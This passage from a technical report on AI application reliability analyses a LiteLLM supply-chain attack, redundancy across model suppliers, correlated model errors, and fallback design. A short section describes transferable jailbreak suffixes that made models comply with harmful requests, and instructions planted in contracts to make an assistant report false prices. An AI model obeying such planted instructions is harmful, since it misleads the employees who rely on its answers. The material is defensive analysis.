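| 10 October, 22:11 | The attacker runs code in LiteLLM's repositories that steals the tokens of two engineers |
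| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker switches off protections and redirects the release pipeline to a lookalike repository |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the container images |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of the malicious release |
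| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or correcting the image tags |

The first failure was an incomplete response to a leak of keys. LiteLLM noticed the leak quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but it missed the master key, which still worked 136 days later. Deleting a secret from a public repository does not make it safe, because someone may already have copied it.

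The second failure made the first one much worse. The agent system needed access to GitHub to propose code changes. Its operators had given it the organisation owner's token, with full permissions, when a separate account limited to proposing changes would have been enough. The token also came from a login that had already passed two-factor authentication, so GitHub did not require a second proof of identity before sensitive changes.

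One control, the repository's approval requirement, held for a while. The attacker first tried to change the release settings through an ordinary proposal, which looks less suspicious, but could not get it approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn the requirement off. The new settings made the pipeline take LiteLLM's code from "Berri-AI/litellm", with an added hyphen, instead of "BerriAI/litellm".

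Publishing a release normally required an engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so that any one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step.

Jensen and Wang argue that the owner's token could have removed the device requirement anyway. They are probably right, but the relaxed rule still helped the attacker, because removing the requirement would have left another conspicuous log entry.

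The LiteLLM compromise was a common-cause failure. The owner's token could override the review of code changes, the choice of source repository and the approval of releases, and the attacker also used it to steal the engineers' tokens. LiteLLM first reported that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls", but the later analysis contradicts this.

The first report also described a different route into the company. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, LiteLLM initially believed that the attacker had found a developer's token in the logs of an internal system. Jensen and Wang's account replaces this explanation and is preferable where early news reports differ from it.

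### What the October release did and whom it reached

Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, examined the package on the day of the attack. The compromised release added three files, which made two programs run whenever Python started. One stole keys and passwords, including any model suppliers' keys stored in the gateway's database. The other, a backdoor, checked a file on GitHub every hour for a server address, then downloaded and ran code from that server.

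Users of the official container image, who had escaped in March, were exposed this time. The pipeline built poisoned images and attached several tags to them, including "latest" and "main-stable". Anyone who started a new container from one of these tags between 11:46 and 14:20 could have received the malware. A company that had specified an older image by its digest, a hash of the image's contents, would have continued to get that image.

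Paying customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise release were unaffected. People who stayed on version 1.106.2 or installed either of the two test versions of 1.107.0 were also unaffected, because the attacker changed only the final release of 1.107.0.

Martin reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, so it was downloaded about 470 times a minute, compared with 780 in March by PyPI's count. The drop may mean that more users had pinned LiteLLM after the first attack, but Wiz and PyPI may have counted downloads differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

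Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the victim's expense. When Martin's article appeared on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, but a company may not know it has been affected, or may know and choose not to disclose it.

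According to the Korean summary, affected users should delete the malicious files before they reinstall LiteLLM with pip. Pip is a Python program, so starting it while those files remain would run the malware again.

### Why the repairs after March did not prevent October

LiteLLM had made serious improvements after the first attack. It released version 1.83.0 six days later from a rebuilt pipeline, and it began to sign its container images. PyPI reports that the project also adopted trusted publishing. But these repairs dealt with the way the attackers had got in before:

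| Weakness in March | Repair | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| The build ran an unpinned scanner | LiteLLM pinned its GitHub build steps | The attacker came in through a leaked key |
| Scans and publishing shared an environment | The new pipeline separated them | The attacker changed the instructions for publishing |
| The build stored permanent publishing credentials | Trusted publishing replaced the PyPI credential with short-lived tokens | The real pipeline published the release |
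| Users could not verify the origin of an image | LiteLLM signed its images | The real pipeline signed the release |
| About 6,000 old branches gave attackers places to hide code | LiteLLM deleted them | The attacker created new branches |

The repairs may have made the attack harder. In March, a stolen PyPI credential was enough to upload a file directly. In October, the attacker had to alter the pipeline, which took an hour and left traces that investigators could follow. But LiteLLM had been less careful with the accounts that controlled the pipeline, and with an experimental agent system that held the most powerful of their tokens.

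After March, PyPI advised projects to require a reviewer to approve each release through a GitHub account. This would not have been enough either, because the October attacker had the tokens of two engineers who could approve releases and of an owner who could remove the requirement. An approval rule is independent of the owner's account only if the owner cannot change it alone. For example, a registry could require a second maintainer to confirm each release with a physical security key, and delay any removal of that requirement by several days.

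LiteLLM had also planned to add SLSA build records after March. A check for "BerriAI/litellm" would have exposed the October release if its record named the lookalike repository as the source of the code. But the attacker had changed the settings of a separate repository that handles releases, and a record that named only that repository would have looked normal.

Comparing the release with the public source code would have been a better test. Singh did this after the attack and found a setting and files in the package that are not in LiteLLM's public repository. In March, LiteLLM had compared 20 older releases with their source to reassure users that they were clean. An independent service that ran the same comparison on every new release could have flagged this one before anyone installed it.

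Such a service would have to allow for some harmless differences. Four configuration files in the October package differed from the source in a way that Singh also found in legitimate releases, and the version tag pointed to an older commit than the one the attacker had used. A check that required an exact match would fail on good releases too, and developers would soon ignore it. Projects could solve this by making their releases match their source exactly, apart from a short, published list of files that the build creates.

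### Detection became faster, but removal did not

In March, 79 minutes passed between the upload and the first report to PyPI. In October, Machluf reported the attack after 27 minutes. The next stage showed no such improvement:

| | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx, March | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |
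| LiteLLM, October | 27 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 44 min |

The first two rows are PyPI's figures, rounded to the minute, and the last follows from The Hacker News' timeline.

In October, much of the delay came from reaching the right people. LiteLLM's staff learned of the malicious release nearly an hour after Machluf's report, shortly before six in the morning in California. PyPI then quarantined the package within about half an hour. The images stayed available for almost another hour because LiteLLM first had to wake the people with access to the image registry.

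PyPI can quarantine a package automatically when enough trusted reporters flag it. It did so for telnyx, but almost two hours after the first report. Acting on fewer reports would remove malware sooner but make it easier to take down a legitimate package with false reports. For a package with millions of downloads a week, a short quarantine that a human must confirm seems a reasonable compromise, since an unnecessary pause of an hour does much less harm than an hour of distributing malware.

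### What LiteLLM changed after October

LiteLLM first removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account, stopped publishing images, and assumed that the attacker had stolen every key LiteLLM owned. It then began revoking the keys for all its internal systems and suppliers, including those with no sign of misuse. Revoking every key takes a lot of work, but the October attack shows the harm that can follow when one is missed.

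LiteLLM also replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. A week later, it published the new key's fingerprint and reported that GitHub now marked the commit with the new key as verified. Until then, a cautious user had little evidence that the key was genuine rather than planted by an intruder.

Since 15 November, the project has used keyless signing. This would not have stopped the October attack, because the hijacked pipeline could still have signed the malicious release in the usual way.

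Other changes deal with accidental flaws in LiteLLM's own code. LiteLLM reports that the security company Trail of Bits has examined the code and proposed repairs. It also says a new private registry will give some organisations fixes for the most serious flaws before the public. Early access protects those organisations from attackers who study a public fix to find the flaw. Everyone else stays exposed for longer, and an attacker who gets into the private registry will learn about flaws that most users cannot yet repair.

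### Defences compared

A three-day cooldown, the example PyPI uses, would have kept the malicious versions from both LiteLLM attacks out of ordinary package installations, since PyPI removed them within hours. This conclusion comes from the timelines, and none of these accounts identifies a company that a cooldown protected. A cooldown in pip also has no effect on container images, so it would not have helped a company that used the "latest" image in October.

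Limits on outgoing connections would probably have reduced the damage. The March malware sent its data to models.litellm.cloud and the October malware to www.litellm.dev. Both addresses look like LiteLLM's own, so an engineer reading the logs might have overlooked them. A firewall that let the gateway contact only its model suppliers would have blocked both. The same rule would be harder to apply to developers' laptops and build servers, which need access to many more sites and often hold valuable keys.

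The table keeps what happened apart from what would probably have happened.

| Defence | Observed in 2026 | What would probably have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lock files and exact versions | In March, they protected LangWatch and the official LiteLLM image | In May and October, they would have protected projects that did not update during the attack |
| Images pinned by digest | No reported case | In October, they would have kept out the poisoned images |
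| Three-day cooldown | No reported case | It would have blocked both LiteLLM packages, but not the October images. It would have blocked the May packages if the registries removed them in time |
| Signatures | In October, LiteLLM's pipeline signed the malicious release | In March, a required signature from the official pipeline would have exposed the direct upload |
| Build records | In May, malicious TanStack packages had valid ones | In March, a required record would have exposed the upload. In October, it would have helped only if it named the source of the code |
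| Approval by two people | In October, the attacker used two engineers' tokens | The stricter device rule would have forced the attacker to switch off another protection |
| Revoking exposed keys | LiteLLM missed one in May, and an attacker used it in October | Revoking it would have closed this route |
| Comparing a release with its source | Singh found the October changes after publication | The same check before publication could have stopped the release |
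| Avoiding a dependency | In May, LiteLLM escaped because it did not use Mistral's package | Other projects that call Mistral's models directly would have escaped too |
| Separate distribution channel | In October, users of the private enterprise release escaped | It would have failed if the attacker had reached that channel as well |
| Limits on outgoing connections | No reported case | They would have blocked the known routes for stolen data in both LiteLLM attacks |
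| Hashes recorded earlier | In March, LiteLLM published hashes of 20 releases it had checked | After the July break-in, they would reveal any change to a model that a user had already downloaded |

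## Using several model suppliers: when redundancy works and when failures coincide

LiteLLM's users could go back to an older release of the gateway, but when the company's language model supplier stops responding, the document assistant stops working too. Adding a second supplier works well against an outage at one of them, but both can go down together, and their models can give the same wrong answer.

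### Cold, warm and active redundancy

A backup supplier can be more or less ready to take over:

| | Cold standby | Warm standby | Active redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal state | An account and settings exist, but the backup gets no requests | The backup gets regular tests and perhaps 5% of real questions | Both suppliers answer real questions all day |
| Time to take over | Hours or days | Seconds or minutes | Seconds at most |
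| Cost | Very little | Upkeep and test requests | Full upkeep of both, and twice the model bill if both answer every question |
| Usual weakness | It has stopped working and nobody has noticed | Its quota is too small for the full load | Employees get answers of uneven style and quality |

The company also has to duplicate much of what surrounds the model. The backup needs its own account, key and means of payment. It also needs a large enough quota, the supplier's limit on each customer's requests per minute. A backup that normally handles 5% of the questions needs room for 20 times its usual traffic, and the company has to arrange this before an outage. The second model also needs its own version of the system prompt and its own run of the regression tests.

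The assistant's other parts need copies too. If the gateway, the vector database and the embedding model all run in one cloud region (a group of data centres in one area), an outage there stops the assistant whichever language model it uses. The copy of the embedding model must come from the same commit as the original, so that the vectors it produces match the stored ones.

Many faults start outside the model. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorts 150 incidents in working AI applications by where they began. Retrieval accounted for 25.3%, outside tools 19.3% and the code that coordinates the steps 18.7%, compared with 20.7% for the model's output. In one case, a scheduled job rebuilt a company's index with a new embedding model while the old one was still embedding users' questions. The system fetched irrelevant documents and wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a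 user complained. A second language model would have received the same irrelevant documents.

Buying the same model through two platforms, such as Claude from Anthropic and from Amazon Bedrock, takes less work than using different models because the prompts and tests need little change. This helps if one platform fails, but not if the model itself has a flaw or its maker retires it.

### The arithmetic of two suppliers

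Suppose that each supplier is available 99.5% of the time, so the unavailable fraction u is 0.005. Let s be the share of each supplier's downtime that comes from a cause common to both, and g the fraction of time that the gateway in front of them is down. The assistant's total downtime is then approximately

U = g + s × u + ((1 − s) × u)²

The middle term is the shared downtime. The last is the chance that both suppliers happen to be down for separate reasons. A year has 8,760 hours, which gives:

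| Arrangement | Inputs | Downtime a year |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier, called directly | u = 0.005 | 44 hours |
| Two suppliers that fail independently | s = 0, g = 0 | 13 minutes |
| Two suppliers with some shared causes | s = 0.1, g = 0 | 4.6 hours |
| The same two behind a gateway that is available 99.9% of the time | s = 0.1, g = 0.001 | 13 hours |

These inputs are illustrative. The 99.5% is realistic for some suppliers, but no published study gives a value for s, and g depends on how well the company runs its gateway.

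The formula is more useful for comparing improvements than for predicting downtime. Starting from the last row, adding a third supplier exposed to the same shared causes would cut downtime by only 11 minutes a year. Halving the share of failures due to shared causes would cut it by about two hours, and using a gateway available 99.99% of the time would cut it by nearly eight. The formula also leaves out failures to switch to the backup. If an untested backup failed to take over one time in five, downtime would rise by almost eight hours a year.

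### How often hosted models go down

Past uptime is a weak reason to choose one model supplier over another, because the ranking can reverse. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, used outages published on the suppliers' status pages up to August 2024 and found that OpenAI's API had been available 99.82% of the time on average and Anthropic's 99.92%. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, using the same status pages, reports 99.94% for OpenAI's APIs and 99.5% for Anthropic's over the 90 days to early September 2026, or about 1.3 hours of downtime against 10.8.

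An individual customer's availability may be lower than these percentages. Chu and colleagues used the suppliers' usual method, which counts a partial outage at 30% of its length, so ten hours of partial outage lower the figure as much as three hours of complete outage. OpenAI's *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025) states that the company's figures combine all models and types of customer, and that any one customer's availability may differ.

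Half of the incidents on OpenAI's API ended within 1.23 hours, and half of those on Anthropic's ended within 0.77 hours. Over 90% of each company's incidents ended within ten hours, but 6% of OpenAI's and 8% of Anthropic's lasted more than a day, so a backup has to be good enough to use for more than a few hours. Incidents were most common on weekdays and between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, so a company that works those hours will experience a disproportionate share of the downtime.

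User complaints suggest that disruption has become more frequent. Ookla, which owns the complaint-tracking site Downdetector, counted days on which a service got more than ten times its median number of reports. These rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* attributes 39 of the 51 to Claude. But a fast-growing service also draws more complaints because it has more users, and complaints mostly concern chat apps. On 2 March 2026, Claude's website was down while its API kept working (Tech Newsday, *Claude experiences global outage amid surge in app downloads*, 2026), so the document assistant would have been unaffected.

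### Whether suppliers fail together

Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different companies and concluded that customers can use one as a backup for another. Their table is less clear for the chat services. ChatGPT had an outage on seven of the 29 days when Claude had one (24%), compared with about 11% of all days. If the two were unrelated, an overlap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. Part of the overlap is probably due to both services failing more often on weekdays, and outages on the same day may not happen at the same time.

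The APIs, which matter more to the document assistant, showed no such pattern. OpenAI's API failed on one of the 25 days when Anthropic's did, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Claude and Character.AI never had an outage on the same day, although Anthropic and Character.AI both used Google's cloud. With so few outages, these counts could miss a shared cause of failure that occurs once a year.

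Two services from one supplier provide much less redundancy than two from different suppliers. In the same data, 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services, though only 8% of OpenAI's incidents affected all four of the OpenAI services studied.

Suppliers can also fail together when shared infrastructure outside their own systems fails. On 18 November 2025, a bug in one feature took down Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large part of the internet, and thousands of services that relied on it. A model supplier that receives its traffic through such a network becomes unreachable when the network fails, even if its own servers are working. Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* describes the Cloudflare outage along with a failure of Amazon's DynamoDB database that affected other services for 22 hours. These failures are rare but long compared with the report's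 median incident of about 90 minutes, so they make up much of the risk that a second supplier may not remove.

The clearest example for AI came on 3 September 2026, when three of the largest services failed on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called this unusual. The times and causes below come mainly from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Notebookcheck:

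| Supplier | What failed | Time (UTC) | Cause the supplier gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's website, API and coding tool | 13:26–16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI | Grok, including its US APIs | About three and a half hours | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool | 14:43–15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |
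| Google | No confirmed outage of Gemini | | |

Anthropic and SpaceXAI compete, but they share hardware. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) records that SpaceXAI owns the chips in that Memphis data centre and that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of the centre's capacity. Bell's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" after the outage. The Claude and Grok outages therefore probably shared a cause, but neither company has confirmed this. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* notes that no supplier has linked the incidents. Some early coverage blamed a region of Microsoft's cloud, but Notebookcheck found no corresponding entry in Microsoft's official history.

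OpenAI's part is harder to explain. ITPro reports speculation that people who could not reach Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since OpenAI's trouble began over an hour after Claude's, but OpenAI's stated cause does not. This kind of overload is still worth planning for. tianpan.co (2026), an engineer's blog, argues that suppliers cannot add AI processors within minutes, as they can ordinary servers, so a surge in demand soon becomes a shortage. If thousands of companies have the same backup supplier, an outage at their main supplier could cause one at the backup, even if the two share no hardware.

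The effect on a customer that morning depended on which two suppliers it used. A company that used Claude with Grok as its backup probably lost both. One that backed up Claude with OpenAI's API may have kept running, because OpenAI's incident record listed parts of ChatGPT and Codex but not the API. If Grok was down for the whole of Claude's main outage, the overlap lasted 2 hours and 50 minutes, about 6% of the 44 hours in the example above. One such morning a year would bring the overlap most of the way to the assumed 10%.

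The company should therefore ask where each supplier runs its models, and ask again from time to time. The contract between Anthropic and SpaceX was only four months old at the time of the outage. Either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026), so whether two suppliers share a data centre can change from one year to the next.

### Independent programs that fail on the same inputs

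A wrong answer is harder to notice than an outage because it can look like a right one, so a company might ask several models the same question and accept the majority's answer. Engineers tried this with ordinary software long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of a program from the same specification, all the versions run together, and a voting program selects the majority result.

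Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions without working together, and each version ran on a million test inputs. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, a surprising number failed in exactly the same way on the same input. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for the problem they studied. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, stress that the individual versions were extremely reliable. Joint failures were rare but much more common than independence predicted.

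Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. One experiment with one program cannot establish how much failures will overlap elsewhere, but it is reason enough not to assume that they won't overlap at all. The overlap probably arose because different people tend to go wrong on the same difficult inputs, which applies widely.

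Testing cannot easily show that two versions fail independently. If each fails once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million runs, so a tester would need several hundred million runs to check this. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* for aircraft and other systems on which lives depend.

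Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that the idea has returned because language models write extra versions of a program cheaply. Programs from one model, or from several similar models, may overlap more than programs written by 27 people.

### Correlated errors across language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% if models picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

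Some of this agreement would occur even between unrelated models, because certain wrong options are more plausible than others. Whatever the cause, two models that choose the same wrong option outvote a third that is right.

Models from the same company agreed more, but on the second leaderboard accuracy had a larger effect. Sharing a company raised agreement by about two percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in just one model's accuracy raised it by more than five. A buyer who chooses the two best models on the market is therefore likely to get a pair whose errors overlap. Supplier names can also mislead buyers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

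Correlated errors can affect people beyond one company. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had chosen independently, 0.3% (0.75²⁰) of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

### What this means for majority voting

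Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

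Nine models with a measured correlation of 0.391 are worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ 4.13). Adding more models of the same kind could not raise that above 2.6. The panel answered 72.0% of the questions correctly and its best member 71.8%, but independent votes would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

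These questions are often ambiguous, so some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. The gap between 72% and 94% would probably be narrower on questions with one clear answer.

Correlations between pairs do not capture everything, either. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that two groups of models can have the same error rates and the same correlations between pairs and still differ in how often all the models are wrong. A small invented example shows why. Two groups of three models, X, Y and Z, answer four yes-or-no questions:

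| Question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y and Z | None |
| 2 | X | X and Y |
| 3 | Y | X and Z |
| 4 | Z | Y and Z |

In both groups, every model is wrong half the time, and every pair is wrong together on one question in four, as expected if their errors were independent. Yet a majority vote gets three questions right in the first group and only one in the second. The highest possible score from picking one model's answer to each question is 75% in the first group, because all three models fail on question 1, and 100% in the second.

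Chen tested 67 models from 21 suppliers on 330 mathematics questions. Every model failed the same 17 (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote among these models, and no program for choosing between them, could therefore have scored above 94.8%. Getting close to such a limit is also difficult. On a mixed set of questions given to 15 models, the best model scored 92.3%, and choosing the right model for each question would have scored 96.7%. One program trained to choose achieved only 9% of that gain, and others achieved none. The newest of these models date from mid-2026, and stronger ones have since appeared, so the percentages will have changed.

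Chen did find that a varied group of models beats repeated answers from one model when all are about equally good. Variety therefore has some value, but accuracy usually matters more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

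where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose that both accept 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36. They are then both wrong on 9.8% of them (0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16). A pair with a correlation of 0.26 would be both wrong on 8.2%. A pair with the original correlation that accepted only 15% of false claims would do better still, at 6.8%.

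The measurements cover 15 downloadable models from five families. Each model's verdict was read with a probe, a small program that classifies the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but the rate of joint mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate of joint mistakes rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A company that wants one model to check another should therefore look first for an accurate checker and only then for a different supplier.

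A company learns more when two models disagree than when they agree. If two models read the same contract and give different notice periods, at least one is wrong, and an employee should look at the contract. For the document assistant, a better check is whether the passage it cites contains the answer, because that compares the answer with the document rather than with another model's answer.

### Attacks that work on several models

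Models share some accidental errors because of how they are trained, but an attacker can also search for shared errors deliberately. Anyone can buy access to the leading models, so an attacker facing a panel of three can test versions of an attack on all three and keep one that works on them all.

An attack that works on one model may need little adjustment to work on another. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of characters that made two small open models comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models that they hadn't used in the search. The strings worked on GPT-3.5 for almost nine requests in ten and on Claude 2 for about one in fifty. Those models are long obsolete, so the rates no longer apply, but the difference shows that a second model may block an attack that works on the first. The only way to find out is to try the same attacks on both.

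Instructions hidden in documents are a particular danger for the assistant. If someone plants a sentence in a supplier's contract telling the model to report a false price, both models receive it in the same prompt. Asking a second model does not remove this common cause of failure. Restricting who can add documents would, and it would also protect the assistant if it used only one model.

### What a second supplier costs

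Adding suppliers improves availability because only one has to work, but it weakens confidentiality because every supplier that receives the company's documents has to keep them secret. If each of two independent suppliers has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks is almost 2%. A cold standby that receives only invented test documents avoids most of this extra risk, but warm and active arrangements that use real questions do not.

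The company also has a second key to protect, usually stored in the gateway, which attackers have targeted before. It has to maintain more code to handle differences in formats, settings and error messages. It also has to follow two suppliers' schedules for retiring models, so it will face roughly twice as many forced migrations.

Testing suffers most easily when a team adds a second model, because the testing budget rarely doubles. Suppose engineers have time to check 200 answers after each change, and a fault affects 2% of questions. If they check 200 answers from one model, the chance of missing the fault completely is about 2%. If they check 100 from each of two models, the chance of missing it in the affected model is 13%.

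For the document assistant, the gain may not justify this. By the earlier arithmetic, two suppliers behind a gateway would save about 31 hours of downtime a year. If outages were spread evenly, about seven of those hours would fall within working time, assuming a 40-hour week. Because outages cluster in working hours, the figure is perhaps twice that. During an outage, employees can open the contracts themselves.

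With a more reliable supplier, adding a second could even increase downtime. At the 99.94% availability that OpenAI reported for its APIs, a single supplier would be down for about five hours a year. Two such suppliers behind a gateway with 99.9% availability would be unreachable for about nine hours a year, nearly all of it because of the gateway. With a single supplier, the company could remove the gateway and call the API directly.

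A company like this one would probably do better with one well-tested supplier and a tested plan for leaving it. It would keep its prompts, test questions and saved answers on its own machines, hold an account with a second supplier on different infrastructure, and run its regression tests there every three months. Once a year, it would switch a few employees to the backup for a day and record how long the change took and what broke. These checks would take a few days of work a year and show whether the company could leave its main supplier, which an unused contract would not.

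A warm standby becomes worth maintaining when an hour's outage would do serious harm, as it might for a service that helps hospital staff or handles thousands of customers at once. This holds only if the company has checked which data centres and networks its two suppliers share.

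## Fallback and graceful degradation: what a system does when its model fails

Because the document assistant has one supplier and a rarely used backup account, it will sometimes have no language model for minutes or hours. If an employee asks about a notice period during an outage, the assistant can retry the request, try another model, show less than a full answer, pass the question to a colleague, or refuse to answer. The company has to choose between these options in advance, because the software must act within seconds.

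### One request, step by step

The control flow for a single question could look like this:

```
answer(question, employee):
    allowed  = documents this employee may read      # if this fails: stop
    passages = search(question, allowed)

    if breaker allows a call:
        for attempt in 0, 1:
            result = call_model(question, passages, timeout = 15 s)
            update breaker with result
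            if result is an answer:
                return check_citations(result, passages)
            if result is a permanent error:
                alert an engineer and leave the loop
            if attempt is 0:
                wait between 1 and 3 seconds, chosen at random

    if an engineer has switched on the backup:
        result = call_backup(question, passages, timeout = 15 s)
        if result is an answer:
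            return check_citations(result, passages)

    return passages + "No written answer is available at the moment."
```

The timeout should be based on measured response times. If 99% of answers arrive within 12 seconds, a limit of 15 seconds cuts off very few good ones. With a limit of five seconds, the system would abandon many answers that were on their way and then request them again. For long answers that appear word by word, the system should instead time how long the first words take to arrive.

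A retry helps with brief, random faults. If 2% of requests fail at random, a single retry reduces the failure rate to 0.04%. Retrying doesn't fix a cancelled key, a retired model or an overlong prompt, so the program should not repeat those requests. Retrying an action is riskier than retrying a question, because a timeout doesn't show whether the action took place. If the assistant could email suppliers, a retry might send the same notice twice, unless it carried the same ID number as the original request so that the mail program could discard the duplicate.

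Only one layer should retry failed requests. If the assistant, the gateway and the supplier's client library each make up to three attempts, one question can become 27 requests (3 × 3 × 3).

During a real outage, both attempts fail and every employee waits about half a minute for nothing. A circuit breaker prevents this by remembering recent failures and skipping calls that will probably fail. It has three states:

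- **Closed.** Requests go through as usual, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open.** The breaker rejects every request immediately.
- **Half-open.** After a pause, the breaker lets a test request through. Success closes the breaker and failure opens it again.

*Making the AI Gateway Resilient to Redis Failures* (Jaffer, 2026) describes the breaker that LiteLLM puts in front of Redis, a fast data store that its gateway uses on nearly every request. The breaker opens after five consecutive failures and tests Redis again after 60 seconds. With the same settings, the document assistant's breaker would open during the third question of an outage, since each question makes two attempts. Later questions would skip the main model, except for about one a minute that would test whether it had recovered.

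Jaffer describes a breaker that lets through a single test request, but the article's code, which may be simplified, lets every caller through once the first has changed the state to half-open. If the service is still hanging, a busy gateway could send it hundreds of requests before the first one times out. The company should set the breaker to count only timeouts and server errors as failures. Otherwise, one employee who pasted in an overlong contract five times could switch off written answers for everyone.

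### What to reduce and what to stop

The last line of the pseudocode provides the reduced service, in which employees get the passages that the search found and read the contract themselves. This is slower but safe. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* recommends this general approach. A hard dependency stops the system when it fails, and a soft one only reduces what the system can do.

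The assistant should stop a function, rather than run a reduced version of it, if the reduced version could do something unauthorised or if people could mistake its result for the full version's.

| Function | What fails | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | Language model | Show the passages alone, with a notice |
| Finding passages by meaning | Embedding model | Search by keyword, with a notice |
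| Adding new documents | Embedding model | Store them in a queue until it returns |
| Checking what an employee may read | Permissions service | Stop, and show nothing |
| Checking that the cited passage supports the answer | Checking program | Withhold the answer and show the passages |
| Loading a new copy of a model | Hash or signature check | Refuse the new copy and keep running the old one |
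| Sending a notice under a contract, if the assistant could do this | Any part | Stop, and leave it to an employee |

Only another copy of the same embedding model can take over from it, since a different model's vectors would not match the stored ones.

Human handling also has limited capacity. If employees ask 300 questions a day and the contracts team can answer 20, sending the team every question would overload it and create a second outage. The assistant could offer to forward only questions with a deadline that day.

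### How retries keep an outage going

A metastable failure outlasts its original cause because the system's own reaction keeps it going. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulated a server that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients give up on a request after five seconds and retry up to five times. The simulation raised the load to 15 a second for ten minutes, then returned it to five.

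The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 waiting requests, but with room for 150 it was still stuck when the simulation ended half an hour later. The load by then was only half the server's capacity.

The difference arises because a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, while a queue of 35 takes only 3.5. When the queue is full, clients have given up by the time the server reaches their requests, so it spends its time on answers nobody is waiting for. Each original request can then arrive six times, which makes up to 30 requests a second and keeps the queue full. With the shorter queue, the server still finishes requests in time and the retries die away.

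Such failures are well documented outside AI. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studied 22 of them at 11 organisations, mostly from public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Most outages of known length lasted hours, and one lasted three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by rejecting requests. Companies publish reports mainly about severe incidents, so milder, shorter cases are probably missing. Isaacs and colleagues also include an OpenAI outage among recent examples.

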